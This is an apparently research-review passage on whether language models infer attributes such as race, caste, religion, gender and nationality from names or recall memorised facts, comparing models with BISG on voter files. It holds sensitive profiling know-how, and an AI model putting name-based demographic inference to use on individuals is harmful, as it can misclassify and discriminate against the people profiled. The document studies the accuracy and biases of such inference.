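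The name of a term gives almost no clue to its seven-digit identifier, so these successes probably came from memorization. Before fine-tuning, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi had sampled 50 answers for each term and recorded whether any of them was correct. Held-out terms with at least one correct answer were more likely to be among the successes. A seven-digit number is so hard to guess that even one correct answer in 50 suggests the identifier was in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning on other terms apparently made some of these weakly memorized identifiers easier to retrieve. However, the model also lost the ability to produce some identifiers that it had produced correctly before fine-tuning, and this was more likely for held-out terms than for terms in the training set.

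Controlling the training text makes it easier to establish that an entity is new to the model. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a large synthetic training set based on a selection of Wikipedia articles, and a test on 600 entities whose articles were left out. Because Wikipedia articles often mention one another's subjects, a held-out title could still appear in the training text. A search of all 77.9 million rows identified the titles that did, so the entities whose titles never appeared could be analyzed separately.

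This test also shows why researchers need to count refusals. One model declined to answer about 66.8% of the 600 entities. When it answered, the reference text supported 61.7% of its claims, leaving out those the text neither supported nor contradicted. Another model declined only 7.2% of the time, and the text supported 81.1% of its claims, counted the same way. The search covered only SYNTH, so it can't show that an entity was new to a model trained on other text. The percentages also don't show how many correct claims came from the name, since some claims would be true of almost any entity of the same kind.

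Randomly assigned facts provide a useful comparison because a person's name gives no clue to them. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) generated 10,000 fictional people, drawing their names and attributes independently. Each person's birth city was picked from a list of 200, with every city equally likely, so a model's expected accuracy on held-out people could not exceed 0.5%, however many of the other biographies it had memorised. A score too high to be explained by chance would point to a leak or a mistake in the test.

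The choice of which entities to hold out together also affects what a held-out test measures. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests how well simple regressions can predict places' coordinates from language models' internal vectors. One version holds out places at random, so the training data still includes other places on the same continent. Another holds out a whole continent at a time. The company experiments resemble the random version, since "Zhangjiajie" occurs in the names of both training and held-out companies. If every company with that word in its name had been held out, the model would have had no Zhangjiajie longitude to copy from the training data.

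## Why does a model learn the pattern instead of only storing each fact?

Models learn that companies with "Zhangjiajie" in their names are in Zhangjiajie because this pattern takes up less capacity than storing each company's longitude separately. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters a little after each batch of examples, also often reaches the pattern sooner. Training doesn't require the pattern, since a model that stored every longitude separately could bring its loss on the training facts down to zero.

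### Which patterns are shortcuts

Researchers often call such patterns shortcuts, but the word fits only some of them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under different conditions. In their simplest example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes.

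Shape, position and size (the moons were smaller) each separated the training pictures, so the pictures alone couldn't determine which rule the network would learn. Similarly, a test on held-out companies from the same table can show that a model has learned more than the individual training facts, but not whether its rule would work on companies from elsewhere. That depends on why the name and the value are related.

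Chinese company law requires a limited company to include words for "limited company" in its name, so a model that reads the legal form from the name is using a relation that will hold for new companies too. But a model can still learn too simple a rule, such as checking only for "Co., Ltd." This shortcut would do well on a table with few branches and fail on a list of branches, because a branch's name can also contain "Co., Ltd.", as in "Hunan Zhongtie Travel Agency Co., Ltd. Lusong Branch".

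Surnames correlate with nationality because families pass on their surnames and often stay in one country. The correlation therefore exists in the population and not just in one dataset, although its strength differs between populations, and migration and marriage break it for individuals such as Daniel Ceccaldi. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls correlations like the one between surnames ending in "kov" and Russian birthplaces spurious, because the surname doesn't cause the birthplace. But a correlation without direct causation can still give the right answer for most new people. A model is using a shortcut when it relies on the correlation for people or populations where the correlation fails.

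Other relations are accidents of data collection. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Similarly, if all the restaurants in a company table came from one city's licensing office, the word "restaurant" would predict that city's longitude. The prediction would work for held-out restaurants in the table but not for restaurants elsewhere. Adding more rows from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem.

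A model trained on only one table cannot distinguish these relations if they are equally reliable in that table, so it learns all three for the same reasons.

### What separate storage costs

The invented country with ten equally common provinces shows how much capacity a pattern can save. Storing one company's province separately takes 3.32 bits, so 100,000 companies take about 332,000 bits. If the model uses the province words in names, it only has to store what the words leave uncertain. With an efficient code, each value costs as many bits as the rule's log loss on it, so expected values are cheap and surprising ones expensive:

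| Companies | Number | Bits for each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province word is right | 57,000 | 0.074 | 4,200 |
| Province word is wrong | 3,000 | 7.49 | 22,500 |
| No province word | 40,000 | 3.32 | 132,900 |
| All | 100,000 | 1.60 on average | 159,600 |

The total is about 160,000 bits, plus the bits needed for the rule. With a list of 152,000 tokens, like the one in the company experiments, it takes about 17 bits to specify a token and 3.3 more to specify its province. Ten such entries take about 205 bits, far less than the saving of more than 172,000 bits.

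The same calculation shows why a model might ignore rare words. A province word saves an average of 2.88 bits per company, so a 20.5-bit entry saves more than it takes to store once the word occurs in at least eight names. A neural network doesn't store rules this compactly, so its real threshold is probably higher. A place name that occurs in hundreds of company names is still clearly worth learning, but one that occurs in only two may not be.

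Whether the saving matters depends on the model's capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this capacity by training GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing each province separately would take about 92,000 parameters, while storing them with the help of the cue would take about 44,000. A model with 60,000 parameters could therefore reproduce every province only by using the names.

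Morris and colleagues then trained models on increasing amounts of ordinary text. The models stored more about specific examples until they reached capacity. With still more text, they stored less about specific examples and relied more on general patterns, as the storage argument predicts. The exact capacity varies with the task and the training method. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated two bits per parameter for facts.

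In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) tested the argument on facts by training a very small BERT, with a single hidden layer, on artificial ones. They put entities into groups of 250 and gave the members of each group many attributes in common, much as most birds can fly. They also added exceptions. When each fact occurred once in the training data, the model memorised all the facts that fitted the group's pattern but only about 80% of the exceptions.

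In the table above, an exception takes 7.49 bits, more than twice as many as a province with no rule, because the model has to override the rule as well as store the value. When Kassner and colleagues repeated each exception ten times, the model learned all the exceptions, but its accuracy on the regular facts fell to about 90%, apparently because both kinds of fact had to share limited capacity. The experiment supports the general argument about patterns but doesn't test name-based prediction, because the entities were arbitrary strings and the model had to infer each entity's group from other facts about it.

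Models also miss patterns that would save capacity. Lu and colleagues trained a model to give a company's legal representative or registration number from its name, and to give the name from the representative or number. Learning both directions was about as hard as learning two unrelated sets of facts, although both express the same fact and should together take little more capacity than one. The same was true when the model had to learn companies' longitudes and the differences between them, which it could have calculated by subtraction. A pattern saves capacity only if the model learns it during training, and a cue in a name is relatively easy to learn because the same word comes before the same value in many examples.

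### Why patterns can come first

Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because models also learn patterns when they have room to memorise everything. Song and Ye (2026) showed this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The task was modular division. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Song and Ye trained each model on half of the possible problems for a prime number and tested it on the other half.

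Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise the answers to the division problems they were trained on, but they became accurate on held-out problems as soon as they were accurate on the training problems. Only larger models memorised first and generalised later, a delay called grokking. To explain the difference, Song and Ye measured how long models of each size took to memorise the same number of random answers. Smaller models took longer to memorise these answers than to learn division. Larger models memorised faster, and the delay first appeared at roughly the size where memorising and learning division took the same time.

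Memorisation time depended mainly on how much of the model's capacity the answers would fill. Song and Ye's fitted formula gives about 37 epochs when the answers fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. A model with room for every fact can therefore still learn a pattern long before it could have finished memorising. Cues in names have exceptions, unlike division, and a model can only memorise those exceptions.

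In the ten-province example, each province word occurs in 6,000 company names, and 5,700 of those companies are in the province it indicates. One pass through the data gives the model 5,700 examples that strengthen the same association but only one example of any particular company, which helps it learn the association first. Geirhos and colleagues point to other influences on what a network learns first. Gradient descent tends to favour simple functions, and high learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) favour simple patterns that many examples share. The usual loss function also does little to drive further learning once a simple predictor works well.

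### What a model learns before it learns individuals

The simplest pattern of all is how common each value is. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed models through training on synthetic biographies. Each fictional person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace from a list of 800 cities and a university from a list of 200. The models learned in three phases:

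1. They quickly learned the overall distribution of values for each attribute. Asked for a birthplace, a model would spread its probability over the 800 cities, whoever the person was. Its loss then matched the entropy of the values, which is log₂ 800, or 9.64 bits, for a birthplace.
2. The loss stayed at about that level for a while. This plateau became about 75% longer each time the number of people doubled.
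3. The models began to connect particular people with their values, and the loss fell again.

A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between tokens. In the first phase, the models attended mostly to the words that indicated the attribute, such as "native of", and less to the name. During the plateau, attention to the name increased, although the loss didn't show this change. Zucchet and colleagues confirmed that the change mattered by training a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau.

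Zucchet and colleagues drew names and values independently, so their experiment can't show when a model learns cues in names. A model can't use a cue before it attends to the name, so it should learn cues after it learns the overall distribution of values. Because many people share a surname, it might learn a strong surname cue before most individual facts, but that is an inference from the other results.

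Their models also became confident about people they had never seen at the same time as they began to learn facts about individuals. Before that, their predictions for new people had followed the overall distribution, which was the best possible answer because the new names contained no real cues. Learning to use names made the models favour particular values for new people, usually wrong ones, though less confidently than for people in the training data.

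*ContinuousBench* (2026) reports less distinct stages of learning in a test of how well models learn from synthetic text. The models picked up the answer format and the general structure of the data while gradually learning facts about individual entities that occurred repeatedly. Some of the synthetic text was generated with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the result. That text seemed to preserve the general structure and some easy cues, but few facts about individuals. Patterns that many records share are more likely to survive such a limit.

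### A theorem about confidence on new points

A model that has learned a pattern will apply it to entities it has never seen. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified kind of learning. In their setup, each entity is a random point on a sphere, and its attribute is either +1 or −1. In one region of the sphere, the value is predictable. It has a 99% chance of being +1 in one part of that region and a 99% chance of being −1 in the other. In the rest of the sphere, the two values are equally likely. The predictable region corresponds to names with a strong cue, and the rest corresponds to names without one.

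The learner uses kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new point x from its similarity to the N training points:

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + … + a_N k(x, x_N)

The kernel k measures the similarity of two points, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights a₁ to a_N. The sign of f(x) is the prediction and its size is the confidence. The average value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98 in the part that favours +1, −0.98 in the part that favours −1, and 0 in the coin-flip region.

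Wang and colleagues ask whether confidence can separate training points from new ones. A detector would treat an answer as remembered if its confidence was above some threshold and as a hallucination if it was below. The result depends on the type of regression:

| Regression | Training points, predictable | Training points, coin-flip | New points, predictable | New points, coin-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
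| Penalty on complicated functions | About 0.98 | About 0 | About 0.98 | About 0 |
| Exact fit, very narrow kernel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact fit that also generalises | 1 | 1 | About 0.98 | About 0 |

The numbers are confidence values for a large amount of training data. A penalty on complicated functions makes the regression average over neighbouring points, so it learns the pattern but does not retain the individual coin flips. With a very narrow kernel, each training point affects only nearby points, so the function matches every training value and is zero almost everywhere else, like a lookup table. The detector then works perfectly, but the regression has learned nothing about new points.

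The main theorem concerns a regression that shows benign overfitting, meaning it fits every training value exactly and still predicts well elsewhere. Adding a small, very narrow kernel to a smooth one can produce this. The smooth kernel learns the pattern, and the narrow one corrects the function at each training point without changing it much in between. The detector then works in the coin-flip region, where confidence is 1 for training points and almost 0 for new ones. It fails in the predictable region, because any threshold below 0.98 also accepts new points.

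The proof starts from earlier results showing that, under benign overfitting, the mean squared distance between f(x) and the average value shrinks towards zero as N grows. The mean absolute distance must then shrink too, and large distances become rare by Markov's inequality. Wang and colleagues state the theorem for every point in a region, but this argument proves it only for most points.

To predict well in the predictable region, the regression must make confident predictions, and 99% of these are correct. The data justify a confidence of 0.98, although Wang and colleagues describe such predictions about unseen facts as overconfident. However, confidence doesn't distinguish a remembered value from an inferred one, or show which 1% of the inferences are wrong.

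### From kernels to transformers

The theorem assumes that the kernel depends only on the difference between two points and has limited smoothness, and that no two training points coincide in a way that makes the weights ambiguous. The average value must also change smoothly across the sphere, so Wang and colleagues separate the regions with thin strips in which it can pass from 0.98 to 0. The points are spread evenly over the sphere, whereas real names form clusters of very different sizes.

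Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to neural networks using a known mathematical result. As a network's width grows toward infinity, the network behaves more and more like kernel regression with a fixed kernel, provided it has suitable starting values and is trained on squared error. This result covers transformers as well as simpler networks, but it doesn't establish that their kernels overfit benignly, which the theorem also requires. Wang and colleagues note that, in a fixed number of dimensions, fitting the data exactly with common kernels usually harms predictions on new points.

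A fixed kernel also means that the network's measure of similarity never changes during training. It did change in the transformers that Zucchet and colleagues studied, which learned to attend to names before they learned facts about individuals. Language models also have finite width and normally train on log loss instead of squared error. The theorem therefore applies to trained transformers only by analogy. Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from experiments on language models, in which stronger correlations made false answers harder to detect.

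## How well do current models infer attributes from unfamiliar names?

Lu and colleagues trained their models on one table of Chinese companies. Commercial models now learn from trillions of words of general text, and researchers can ask them to infer an attribute from a name without training them on the task. Most recent tests are about people. The most detailed ones are about race, because some American states record it when voters register and researchers can compare the models with an older statistical method.

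### Surname tables and neighbourhoods

American researchers who have people's names and addresses but not their race commonly use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two tables from the US Census, one with the racial make-up of each common surname and one with the racial make-up of each area. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) gives the probability of race r as

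P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σᵣ′ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in the area. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a county is home to 2% of the country's Black residents and 0.5% of its White residents. For someone in that county with that surname, the odds of being Black rather than White are (0.5 × 2) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4, so the probability of being Black is 80%.

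The formula assumes that surname and area of residence are independent among people of the same race. It also gives the area a lot of weight when a surname is uninformative. *STRATA* (2025), which presents a rival method, cites an earlier finding that BISG often classifies members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. Dasanaike and Imai explain in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) that BISG relies only on the area when a surname is missing from the Census table, which covers only names with at least 100 bearers. An extended version adds first names and assumes that they are also independent of surname and area within each race.

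### Ten thousand voters per state

In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Noah Dasanaike, a political scientist at Harvard, compared BISG with language models on voters in Florida and North Carolina who had stated their own race. Each state's sample had 10,000 voters: 2,500 White, 2,500 Black, 2,500 Hispanic and 2,500 Asian. The majority-value baseline was therefore 25%. The prompt gave a voter's name and county and asked for one category. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash did best in this comparison:

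| Information | Gemini, Florida | BISG, Florida | Gemini, North Carolina | BISG, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 69.7% | – | 68.3% | – |
| Surname and county | 76.0% | 68.2% | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| Full name | 82.8% | – | 82.3% | – |
| Full name and county | 83.8% | 78.0% | 83.5% | 78.4% |

In Florida, adding first and middle names to the surname raised Gemini's score by 13.1 points. Adding the county raised it by 6.3 points when Gemini had only the surname, but by only 1.0 when it had the full name. Most of the usable information was therefore in the name, and much of it was in the first and middle names, which standard BISG ignores. The county may add little to the full name because it mostly repeats the same information, or because Gemini uses it poorly. DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight Chinese model, did slightly worse in Florida with the county than without it.

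Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested the parts of names separately on 2,000 North Carolina voters with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Counting missing answers as wrong, the model classified about 56% of voters correctly from the surname, 40% from the first name and 73% from both. Surnames were more useful overall, but among the Black voters it classified, the model was right for 43.1% from first names and 31.7% from surnames. Methods based on surnames do badly for Black voters because Black and White Americans share many surnames. In Dasanaike's Florida sample, standard BISG identified 48.8% of Black voters, BISG with first and middle names 67.0%, and Gemini 81.7%.

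Balanced samples favour methods that are good at identifying minorities. In North Carolina, Gemini correctly classified 80.0% of Black voters, against 65.2% for BISG with first and middle names, but only 84.4% of White voters, against 92.9%. White voters are about 71% of the people in these four categories on the state's voter file, so always answering "White" would score about 71%. Weighting each group's result by its share of the file puts BISG ahead, at 85.9% against 83.4% for Gemini. The same effect explains why BISG scored 68% on the balanced Florida sample, when *STRATA* cites about 85% for Florida voters in their usual proportions.

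Dasanaike also ran a panel of 35 models on smaller balanced samples of 2,000 voters from Florida, North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina. With each model at its lowest reasoning setting, 30 of the 35 beat standard BISG in all four states, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash also beat the version of BISG that includes first and middle names in all four. No model with fewer than 100 billion parameters beat that version in any state. Larger and newer models didn't always do better. The very large Qwen3.8-2.4T scored 66.7% in Florida, slightly below standard BISG, and GPT-6 Luna did worse than the much older GPT-4o in every state.

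Small models can improve a great deal with a little training. Qwen3-0.6B classified only 7.3% of Florida voters correctly. Random guessing would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. After fine-tuning on 1,200 names that Gemini had labelled, its accuracy rose to 75.7%. Because 1,200 names can't cover most surnames, the model must have relied on spelling patterns, associations from its pretraining, or both.

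### Could the models be remembering the voters?

A voter file lists voters' names and races, so a model that had memorised it could do well without inferring race from names. Dasanaike looked for signs of memorisation in several ways.

One comparison tested whether Gemini 3.0 Flash was recalling voters by using states whose voter files differ in how easy they are to get. North Carolina offers its file as a free download, and Florida releases its file on request. Alabama charges about $37,000, South Carolina restricts bulk access, and neither file has ever been online. If the model were recalling voters, its lead over BISG should have been largest in North Carolina. In the panel, its lead over standard BISG was 10.5 points there, 12.8 in Florida, 10.0 in Alabama and 10.8 in South Carolina. Against BISG with first and middle names, it led by 0.1 points in North Carolina and 3.1 in South Carolina,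 and trailed by 0.6 in Alabama. Neither pattern suggests recall. But the states also differ in other ways, and a voter's name and race can appear in other text. Commercial data firms also hold copies of voter files, so models may have trained on files that were never online.

Registration dates allow a more direct test, because people who first registered after a model's training data was collected can't be in any voter file it trained on. Gemini was right for 81.8% of 400 North Carolina voters who first registered in 2025 and 84.5% of 400 who had registered by 2010. The margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus five points, so the test could easily miss a modest contribution from recall. Pipal and colleagues had a larger sample of recent registrants. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, classified 675 people who registered after its training cutoff and was right for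 81.5% of them, compared with 82.6% of earlier registrants. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model did slightly better on recent registrants than on earlier ones. New voters may still appear elsewhere in the training data, for example if they had moved from another state.

Dasanaike also made synthetic names by shuffling first and middle names among voters of the same race and pairing them with new surnames from that race. None of the resulting full names occurred in the voter files, though some may belong to real people elsewhere. Gemini's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 84.5% in North Carolina and from 83.2% to 84.2% in Florida, so its accuracy didn't depend on having seen the full names. The increase may come from the shuffling itself, because people whose surname is unusual for their race may often have an unusual first name too, and shuffling tends to separate these two misleading cues.

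When Dasanaike pooled the two large samples, Gemini was right for 86.5% of voters whose surnames were missing from the Census list and 82.6% of those with the most common surnames. This also suggests that Gemini doesn't rely on recalling familiar names, since a model that did should have been more accurate on the common ones. BISG was right for only 42.9% of voters with unlisted surnames, but that is because it lacks data on those names, so it isn't evidence about recall.

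Together, these results make it unlikely that recall of individual voters explains much of the accuracy. They don't show where the models learned the cues. A model trained on North Carolina's voter file could learn that certain names are more common among Black voters, then apply this to a voter in Alabama who wasn't in the file. That would still be name-based prediction, as it was for the Zhangjiajie companies.

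Models are more likely to recall public figures than ordinary voters. In a set of local elected officials, Gemini correctly predicted the race of 90.4% when given their names and cities, but 81.4% when given only their names. For ordinary voters, removing the county had lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point. The city may have helped Gemini infer race, or it may have helped it identify the particular official.

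### More distinctive names, better answers

Dasanaike used Lebanon's voter file to test whether accuracy depends on how distinctive a group's names are. The file records each voter's religious sect and isn't readily available online. Dasanaike drew 500 voters from each of the seven largest sects and gave the models their names and regions. Gemini identified the correct sect for 66.5% of voters, compared with 14% for random guessing. It was right for 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are very distinctive, but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians.

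The names and regions contain more information than the lower figure reflects. Dasanaike built a version of BISG from the Lebanese file itself, leaving out each voter in turn, and it was about 63% accurate overall with the same regions. It did best on geographically concentrated sects, including Greek Catholics. Some models also miss information that others use. Given the same names, Gemini identified 55.4% of Druze voters and GLM-5-Turbo identified 0.6%.

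In India, Gemini assigned people to one of four official caste categories. It was right for 75.3% of people in land records from Bihar and 57.7% of elected village heads in Rajasthan. Many names in Bihar include a surname associated with a caste, such as Paswan or Dusadh, while names in Rajasthan seem to have fewer consistent caste markers. For members of the Scheduled Castes, a category of historically disadvantaged groups, accuracy was 93.3% in Bihar and 56.0% in Rajasthan.

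Some names give hardly any indication of the attribute being inferred. About 2.4% of Costa Ricans are Indigenous according to the census, but many have Spanish names like those of the majority. Gemini's estimate from the voter roll was 0.2%, and none of the four other models' estimates exceeded 0.4%.

When the true values are unknown, Dasanaike suggests comparing several models' answers to judge whether a task is feasible. Across eight settings, the rate at which three models agreed had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their average accuracy. Costa Rica shows that this check can mislead when names offer no cue, because models can agree that nearly everyone belongs to the majority and all be wrong about the same people.

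### Gender, nationality and drug names

Accuracy on gender depends even more on how clearly the name indicates it. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) reports that four models correctly classified 98% to 100% of first names from lists of clearly male and female names. User names on StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, are messier. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B agreed with human judges on 88% of names and Mistral-7B on 80%. About 80% of the names were male, so always answering "male" would have done roughly as well as Mistral.

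Chinese given names written in the Latin alphabet are much harder, because men and women share many of them. They also offer a rare chance to estimate the best accuracy any predictor could reach. Pipal and colleagues took 10,000 such names, deliberately including many ambiguous ones, from a dataset that records the gender of about 30 million company shareholders. Always guessing each name's more common gender would be right for 79.7% of people on average in their sample. The true limit is probably a little lower, because some names had as few as ten bearers, and in such small groups one gender can look more common by chance.

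Gemini 2.5 Flash answered for only 28.4% of the names. Its expected accuracy on those was 78.7%, and the highest possible was 84.0%. Haiku answered for 8.2%, with an expected accuracy of 78.9% and a possible 85.6%. Both models came within about five points of the maximum on names where more than 80% of bearers were of one gender, but fell 10 to 13 points short on names where 60% to 80% were. On the most evenly divided names, every tool's accuracy was between 50.9% and 52.0%, but even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 55%.

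Leaving unclassified names out of the score makes these models look more accurate than they are. Haiku classified only half of the North Carolina voters and was right for 89.3% of those, much like the predictor in the ten-province example that answers only when a name contains a province word. When pyethnicity, a classifier trained on voter files, answered only for the half it was most confident about, it was right for 94.1%. Pipal and colleagues don't report whether pyethnicity's training data included the same voters, so some of that accuracy could come from memorization.

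Models often decline to answer because they are uncertain. When Pipal and colleagues asked Haiku to infer gender from 200 Chinese names, it answered for 8% and was right for 94% of those, or about 15 out of 16. When they instead asked which gender each name was more commonly associated with, it answered for every name and was right for 55%. For race, safety training may be part of the reason models decline. Haiku classified fewer voters when it was also given their county, even though the county is useful information, perhaps because the request looked more like a question about an identifiable person.

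Nationality has many more possible answers. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on names from 99 nationalities, with similar numbers from each, so always guessing the most common nationality would be right about 1% of the time. Without any examples, the model identified the correct nationality for 75.9% of the names. The best of six classifiers that Inoshita trained on about 60,000 names got 48.1% right.

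When GPT-4.1-mini got a person's nationality wrong, it still chose a country in the right region of the world 43% of the time (788 of 1,831 people). XLM-RoBERTa, one of the trained classifiers, did so about as often, at 41%. Inoshita concludes that the language model's mistakes tend to be near misses and cites a regional accuracy of 86.2%, but that figure includes the people whose nationality the model got right. GPT-4.1-mini was also less accurate when Inoshita asked it directly for one of 14 regions (71.5%) than when its nationality answers were converted into regions. A coarser question should be easier, so the model may have grouped countries into regions differently from Inoshita.

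Inoshita didn't test whether the model recognised the people in the dataset, and a follow-up study shows that recognition can be hard to separate from inference. In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, Inoshita (2026) had a model list famous people with the same or a very similar name, then took a vote among their nationalities. This raised accuracy to 81.7%. If the model lists other people called Tanaka, their nationalities help predict a stranger's. But if the person in question is famous, the model can list that very person and recall their nationality instead of inferring it.

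Models can make similar inferences from the names of things. *What's in a Name?* (2026) tested ten models on fictitious drugs whose names had real endings like those on WHO's list. The endings shifted the models' answers towards the corresponding class of drug, even though one option was that the drug didn't exist.

### Majority answers, reasoning and confidence

When names are ambiguous, models tend to favour the largest groups. In Uganda, Gemini classified 24.7% of voters as Baganda, compared with 16.5% of the population in the census. In Nepal, GLM-5-Turbo classified 49.8% of voters as Chhetri, three times the census share of 16.6%.

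A predictor can produce this distortion even when it gives the best possible answer for every person. Suppose 100 people have names that are equally common in two groups, and 60 of them belong to the larger group. Assigning all 100 to the larger group is the most accurate policy and is right 60% of the time, but it puts that group's share at 100%. Giving each person a 60% probability and adding these up would produce the correct share, but a model asked for a single category doesn't report those probabilities.

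Some models predicted the majority group far more often after reasoning at length. GPT-5.4 mini classified 73% of voters across the four American states correctly with reasoning off, but only 33% at a high reasoning setting, where it labelled 91% of the balanced sample as White. Accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna. Relying on the fact that most Americans are White could explain some of this extreme shift, but not all of it, since the names were just as informative as before. However, more reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.5 by about two points. In Inoshita's test of nationality, asking GPT-4.1-mini to analyse the name step by step lowered its accuracy from 75.9% to 70.9%, while asking it to review its first answer raised it to 77.6%.

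Expected calibration error measures the average gap between the probability a model assigns to its answers and how often those answers are right. In Florida, it was 0.16 for GPT-4o, which was overconfident, and 0.10 for BISG. Gemini doesn't report the probabilities of its answers, so Dasanaike trained a simple classifier on its labels. The classifier's calibration error was 0.03.

Even well-calibrated probabilities can give badly wrong estimates of differences between groups. Dasanaike used the classifier to estimate how much more likely minority voters were than White voters to be registered Democrats. The estimates were off by 24.5 percentage points on average, and none of the six uncertainty intervals contained the true gap. If a Black Democrat and a White Republican have names that each give a 50% probability of being Black, each person counts half towards each group, and the difference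 between their parties disappears from the estimate. Statistical corrections require assumptions about how names, places and the outcome are related.

### From a group to a person

Gemini's answers reproduced India's religious make-up with an average error of 0.3 percentage points, but the comparison used only national totals, so it does not show whether Gemini classified any individual correctly. If Gemini classified one Hindu as Muslim and one Muslim as Hindu, both answers would be wrong but the totals would not change.

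The errors also vary with neighbourhood wealth and age. Both BISG and Gemini tended to classify Black voters as White more often in richer neighbourhoods. This tendency was about half as strong with Gemini in three of the four American states, but no weaker in Florida, and there was no general improvement for Hispanic voters. Hispanic voters with names that are common among White people tend to live in wealthier areas, so using the name instead of the area doesn't remove the problem. Pipal and colleagues found that the Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were about five years older than Black voters overall, possibly because distinctive first names are more common in younger generations.

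The size of a group also affects how likely a model's label for one person is to be correct. Gemini identified 84.5% of Asian voters in North Carolina. If it also labelled 1% of everyone else as Asian, about 97% of the people it labelled Asian in the balanced sample would be Asian. With the same error rates, the figure would be only about 62% on the state's actual voter file, where Asian voters are 1.9% of the total.

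## How can a guess from the name be told apart from a remembered fact?

A single correct answer can't show whether a model remembered a fact or guessed it from the name. Poerner and colleagues imagine a quiz contestant who is asked for the native languages of two French actors. For Jean Marais, whose first name is typically French, the contestant correctly answers French. For Daniel Ceccaldi, whose surname sounds Italian, the contestant wrongly answers Italian. The contestant scores 50% but may have guessed both answers from the names.

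BERT gave the same two answers. For three other French-speaking actors, it answered Albanian (Orane Demazis), Spanish (Sylvia Lopez) and English (Annick Alane).

The quiz was a criticism of LAMA, the benchmark on which Petroni and colleagues had tested BERT. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the gap in a sentence stating it. They argued that LAMA scores are a lower bound on what a model knows, because it might fill more gaps correctly if the sentences were worded differently. But their definition counts correct guesses as knowledge, so a score can also be too high.

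### Removing the helpful names

Poerner and colleagues made a harder version of the benchmark, LAMA-UHN (short for "unhelpful names"), by applying two filters. The first removed the 12% of questions whose answer appears in the entity's name. For the second, they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name is common in, and deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three for any part. This removed more than half of the questions about nationality and native language.

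They then compared the ordinary BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, with a variant that received an entity vector in place of the name:

| Questions | BERT with names | BERT with entity vectors |
|---|---|---|
| All of LAMA | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| After the first filter | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| After both filters (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2% | 28.2% |

The nine-point fall in the first column doesn't prove on its own that BERT had been guessing from names. The filters delete a question whenever the name gives away the answer, even if the model remembers the fact. The deleted questions may also have been easier for other reasons, such as being about better-known people.

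The entity vectors are a control for this. Each one represents one Wikipedia page and comes from a program that learns from the links between pages and their associated words. Poerner and colleagues converted these vectors into a form that BERT could use, then gave BERT one vector for Jean Marais instead of the tokens in his name. This variant couldn't read the name. It started with almost the same accuracy and lost only 0.9 points when those questions were deleted, so they were easier mainly for a model that could read names.

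However, the entity vectors also contain information, so the 28.2% doesn't measure what BERT had stored. The 20.2% may also understate what BERT remembered. The second filter relies on BERT's own associations, so it keeps the people whose names suggest a wrong answer to BERT or none, and a strong cue to a wrong answer can hide a weakly stored fact.

### Common answers and tuned prompts

Removing helpful names doesn't stop a model from guessing common values. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) report in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* that always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact is right 23.8% of the time on LAMA-UHN. BERT, with the original hand-written prompts, was right 21.8% of the time by their way of averaging.

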